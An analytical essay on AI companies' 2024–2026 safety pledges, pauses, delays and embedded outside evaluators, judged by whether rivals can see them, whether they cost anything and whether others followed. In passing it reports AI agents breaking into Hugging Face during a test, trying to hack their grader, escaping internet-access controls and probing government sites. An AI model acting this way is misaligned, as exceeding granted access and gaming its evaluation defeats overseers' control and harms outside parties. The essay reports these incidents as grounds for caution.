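Nobody outside the AI companies knows how their leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, but the companies' promises and actions give some evidence. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has reason to say so, to let the others check, and to give something up to be believed. A company that only wants its rivals to slow down can say the same things while giving up less.

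OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most capable models improve each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. OpenAI also suggested that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what an international inspection agency might later require.

### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to set out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, but each company set its own threshold and judged its own compliance.

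Companies have since written exceptions into their policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly announce any change to its requirements. In a stag hunt, it is reasonable to leave once another hunter has left, but under such a clause one careless company can lead others to loosen their rules.

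Anthropic has also revised its promises. In its 2023 policy, it graded models by danger and promised to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that its current policy specifies which capabilities would trigger the fourth level, though it no longer includes the detailed warning-sign tests the company first promised.

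Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise could have left Anthropic hunting the stag alone, pausing while its competitors continued. The new policy is easier to keep, but a rival close behind can no longer count on Anthropic to pause.

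### The June proposal and the employees' letter

On 4 June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic favoured giving the world "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It said its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" but gave few specifics.

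Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes this as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Anthropic would never have to keep because one of them would always refuse. The quoted wording is weaker than that, since wanting the option to pause does not commit Anthropic to using it. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

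In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, either in one country or internationally. Developers would need such tools before they could trust an agreement to slow down.

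### The September call and the replies

In January 2026, Amodei said that slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts this with the position Amodei took on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

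One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. The other was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in which no one had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet. He proposed three steps.

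1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
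3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The New Indian Express' opinion article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* counts the head of Google DeepMind as a third supporter, but notes that none of them named a rate of progress, so their endorsements required nothing of them. The endorsements were cheap talk, except for Altman's promise about evaluators, which outsiders could check.

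On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

### Did the companies let the evaluators in?

Anthropic acted on its pledge about five weeks after making it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's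 findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Two other evaluators started with more limited access.

Before that, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that helps an evaluator judge whether a model is dangerous can also help a rival copy it.

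Openness may not reassure rivals. A rival who read METR's report of 5 November learned that Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace, had been accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR looked mainly at progress before the September pledge, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic broke the pledge.

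OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work.

- **Apollo Research** looks for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and asks whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish its findings.
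- **METR** assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards.
- **Transluce** reviews OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training.

These arrangements are narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee contacts Apollo and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

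OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's earlier pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

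This is still the clearest case of one developer following another. Anthropic acted without waiting, and OpenAI publicly promised to match it, then did part of what it had promised.

Amodei (2026) thinks that such imitation often happens more quietly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the method can spread only practices that job candidates can see and care about.

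### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI has cited its September pause as evidence of restraint. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had bypassed the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

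OpenAI had strong reasons to pause that had nothing to do with its rivals. Agents that escape their controls can harm customers, damage the company's reputation and get it sued. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company might pause under such pressure even if it meant to race again as soon as it could. The pause may have set OpenAI back, but rivals can infer little from it about whether OpenAI would slow down to cooperate with them.

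In April, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept it from general release from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic did not make the decision conditional on what other developers did. But withholding Mythos only limited who could use a finished model, and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

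### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and better alignment with human intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary.

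Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the period. He compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away.

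According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company says it has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and has held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

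How much the delay sets a developer back depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. The actual loss is less than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei acknowledges will recover part of the lost time.

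Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research sets Anthropic back less than the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would. During the wait, Anthropic can keep using its previous model to build the next one, so it gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Under the legal minimum, a company releasing models at that rate could have a newer one ready before it was allowed to use the last one for capabilities research.

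Amodei says that these steps voluntarily follow his proposed rules and that he hopes they will be useful to other companies, so they were partly meant to encourage others to do the same. But protecting a valuable model from theft also serves Anthropic's own interests. If Anthropic would have needed the six weeks for that anyway, rivals should treat them as weaker evidence that it will cooperate. The same applies to the nuclear weapons that the United States was ready to give up in 1991 whatever Moscow did.

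### What OpenAI offered the same day

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and letting society raise the limits as safety methods improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could monitor what its models were doing.

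OpenAI says it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is almost a definition of strategic uncertainty. It also says shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind. If OpenAI means this, it would say yes when asked whether it would hold back knowing for certain that the others were doing so.

As a first step, OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and says this information is competitively sensitive. However, the measure is hard to compare between companies because they calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A shared limit would need a common test that no company could adjust to suit itself.

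OpenAI set no numerical threshold or date, and did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in the post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. Amodei's proposal is more specific. He asks Congress for mandatory testing and for an agency that could block dangerous models.

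### What Google, Meta and xAI did

Google kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google must have begun training these models some time before their release, so the releases do not prove that it refused to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models within ten days of the September essay.

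Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected coordination and told developers to police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel. ETV Bharat reported in September that he also pointed to Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety concerns as a sign that companies can slow down individually. Such a delay would be a sacrifice, but Meta offered it as an argument against a joint slowdown.

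Musk endorsed the September essay without saying what xAI would do. According to The New Indian Express, a month earlier he and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had each called the president to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, which they said would entrench the three leading companies. Musk could consistently oppose that regulator and support a slower pace, but rivals had little reason to think that xAI would slow down. xAI agreed to an outside auditor when it signed the White House accord, but the accord does not limit how fast a company can develop AI.

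### How the moves compare

The table applies four questions to the main steps, as things stood in early December 2026. The costs are largely the companies' own claims.

| Step | Could rivals see it? | Did it cost the mover? | Was it conditional? | Did anyone follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The promises, but little of the compliance | Little at the time | No | 16 companies signed together |
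| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June 2026 | Yes, once Anthropic announced it | Part of its lead, says Amodei | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's call for an option to pause, June | Yes, but it was only a statement | No | Critics read it as depending on every rival | OpenAI preferred to leave the rules to governments |
| Anthropic admits evaluators, pledged in September | Partly, through METR's reports | Some secrecy and control | No | OpenAI, in part |
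| OpenAI's pause, September | Only through its announcements | Yes, says OpenAI | No, but incidents prompted it | No rival presented a pause as a response |
| White House accord, September | The signatures | Little so far | No formal condition | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, disclosed in autumn | The announcement, but not the dates | Up to six weeks or more, says Amodei | No, but Anthropic decides when it ends | Too early to tell |
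| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | No | Probably little | No | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's shared limits and perplexity figures, November | The figures, though they are hard to compare | Some secrecy | The limits need common standards, the figures did not | Too early to tell |

The most burdensome steps were among the hardest to check, and most of the steps that several companies took together were only a small burden. Letting in outside evaluators comes closest to a useful first move, because it imposed some burden, rivals could see whether a company had done it, and OpenAI could copy it without first making an agreement.

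### Why outsiders cannot check a delay

Tech Trenches points out that people outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and may not see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway.

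Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is the best evidence that it postponed something. On 26 October, before the essay, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. Another reader on LessWrong thought that employees would expose a fake delay. But a rival couldn't learn from either safeguard exactly how much computing Anthropic gave up.

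The same difficulty would affect any wider agreement. The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions. The article concludes that a limit on the rate of self-improvement would require a way to measure that rate, which nobody has built.

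The six METR staff at Anthropic could partly verify a single company's delay by confirming when pretraining started and checking records of which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but according to Tech Trenches he does not say that anyone checks the waiting period or will publish a log. Adding that check would take Anthropic little effort and would make its restraint much easier to believe. OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments and could not do the same without wider access.

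### Antitrust law

US antitrust law may prevent rival AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products could be one. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

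Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised in June. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His September plan included an antitrust waiver that would let developers agree on limits to the rate of progress.

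A company can generally slow down by itself, publish its reasons and let evaluators in. It is much riskier for two companies to promise each other privately that each will delay its models if the other does, and even a public offer could look like an invitation to collude. Antitrust law therefore discourages conditional pledges, which would protect a cautious developer from slowing down alone, and leaves it the option of moving first and risking that others won't follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is right that the leading companies need no permission to slow down separately, but they may need it to make slowing down conditional on each other.

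A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, because no developer would have to make an agreement with a competitor. It would also add an enforcer to the stag hunt, which may be why Amodei calls legislation the only way to ensure widespread compliance.

### Investors, China and the president

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and described a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Managers may find it harder to give up a lead that shareholders have paid for.

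So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This doesn't show that investors would accept a longer pause, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as it joined a group of global indexes, and investors could already have read about the postponement in the prospectus.

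A US law would not bind Chinese developers, which complicates coordination. Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and Chinese companies released new flagship models almost every month in 2026. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he has welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

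The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is behind stops racing if it fears a catastrophe enough. On that view, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more for a joint slowdown than restricting chips, but Amodei's September essay gave such sharing much less space than chip restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

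President Trump has been hostile to a slowdown. After the September essay he called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes that the winner takes everything, he will need far more assurance about China before he accepts restraint. He does not oppose every safety measure, since he signed the White House accord two weeks later. That accord calls for controls and audits at companies but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Calls for restrictions on AI are growing, and the politics may change when a new Congress sits in January.

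### The dispute over motives

Many critics think Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Testing, embedded evaluators and a compulsory wait cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so they burden newcomers more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would create a cartel of established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

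The American Conservative also doubts that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business is another of its evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who inspects them, unlike banks, whose examiners work for the supervisor. Rivals have good reason to consider an evaluator's independence when deciding how much to believe its report, whatever Amodei's motives are.

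The suspicion grew in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked to reporters. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. One of Anthropic's policy staff then said the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules that would set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

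Some facts don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies rarely capture a government that is punishing them. Alex Tabarrok, the economist who proposed paying a bonus to people who sign a failed assurance contract, says that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while AI companies are asking for rules in public before a wary electorate. A rule can also make everyone safer even if a company profits from it. It is more useful for rivals to ask whether Anthropic would obey the rules it proposes even when they put it at a disadvantage. So far it has followed weaker versions of several of them.

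Other critics agree that the danger is real but think the steps are far too small. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". He also thinks that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices.

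Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. But he considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", because he expects AI to bring great benefits and thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. When people complained about Anthropic's continued releases, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

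A reader on LessWrong offered a calculation that could justify this position. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it builds the most powerful systems quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. These figures are the reader's, not Anthropic's. Anthropic would then believe that stopping alone would make the world less safe, even though it might gladly slow down with everyone else. But every developer may think it is the careful one, which would give each a reason to keep going. Reassurance about its rivals' intentions would not remove that reason unless it also came to trust their competence.
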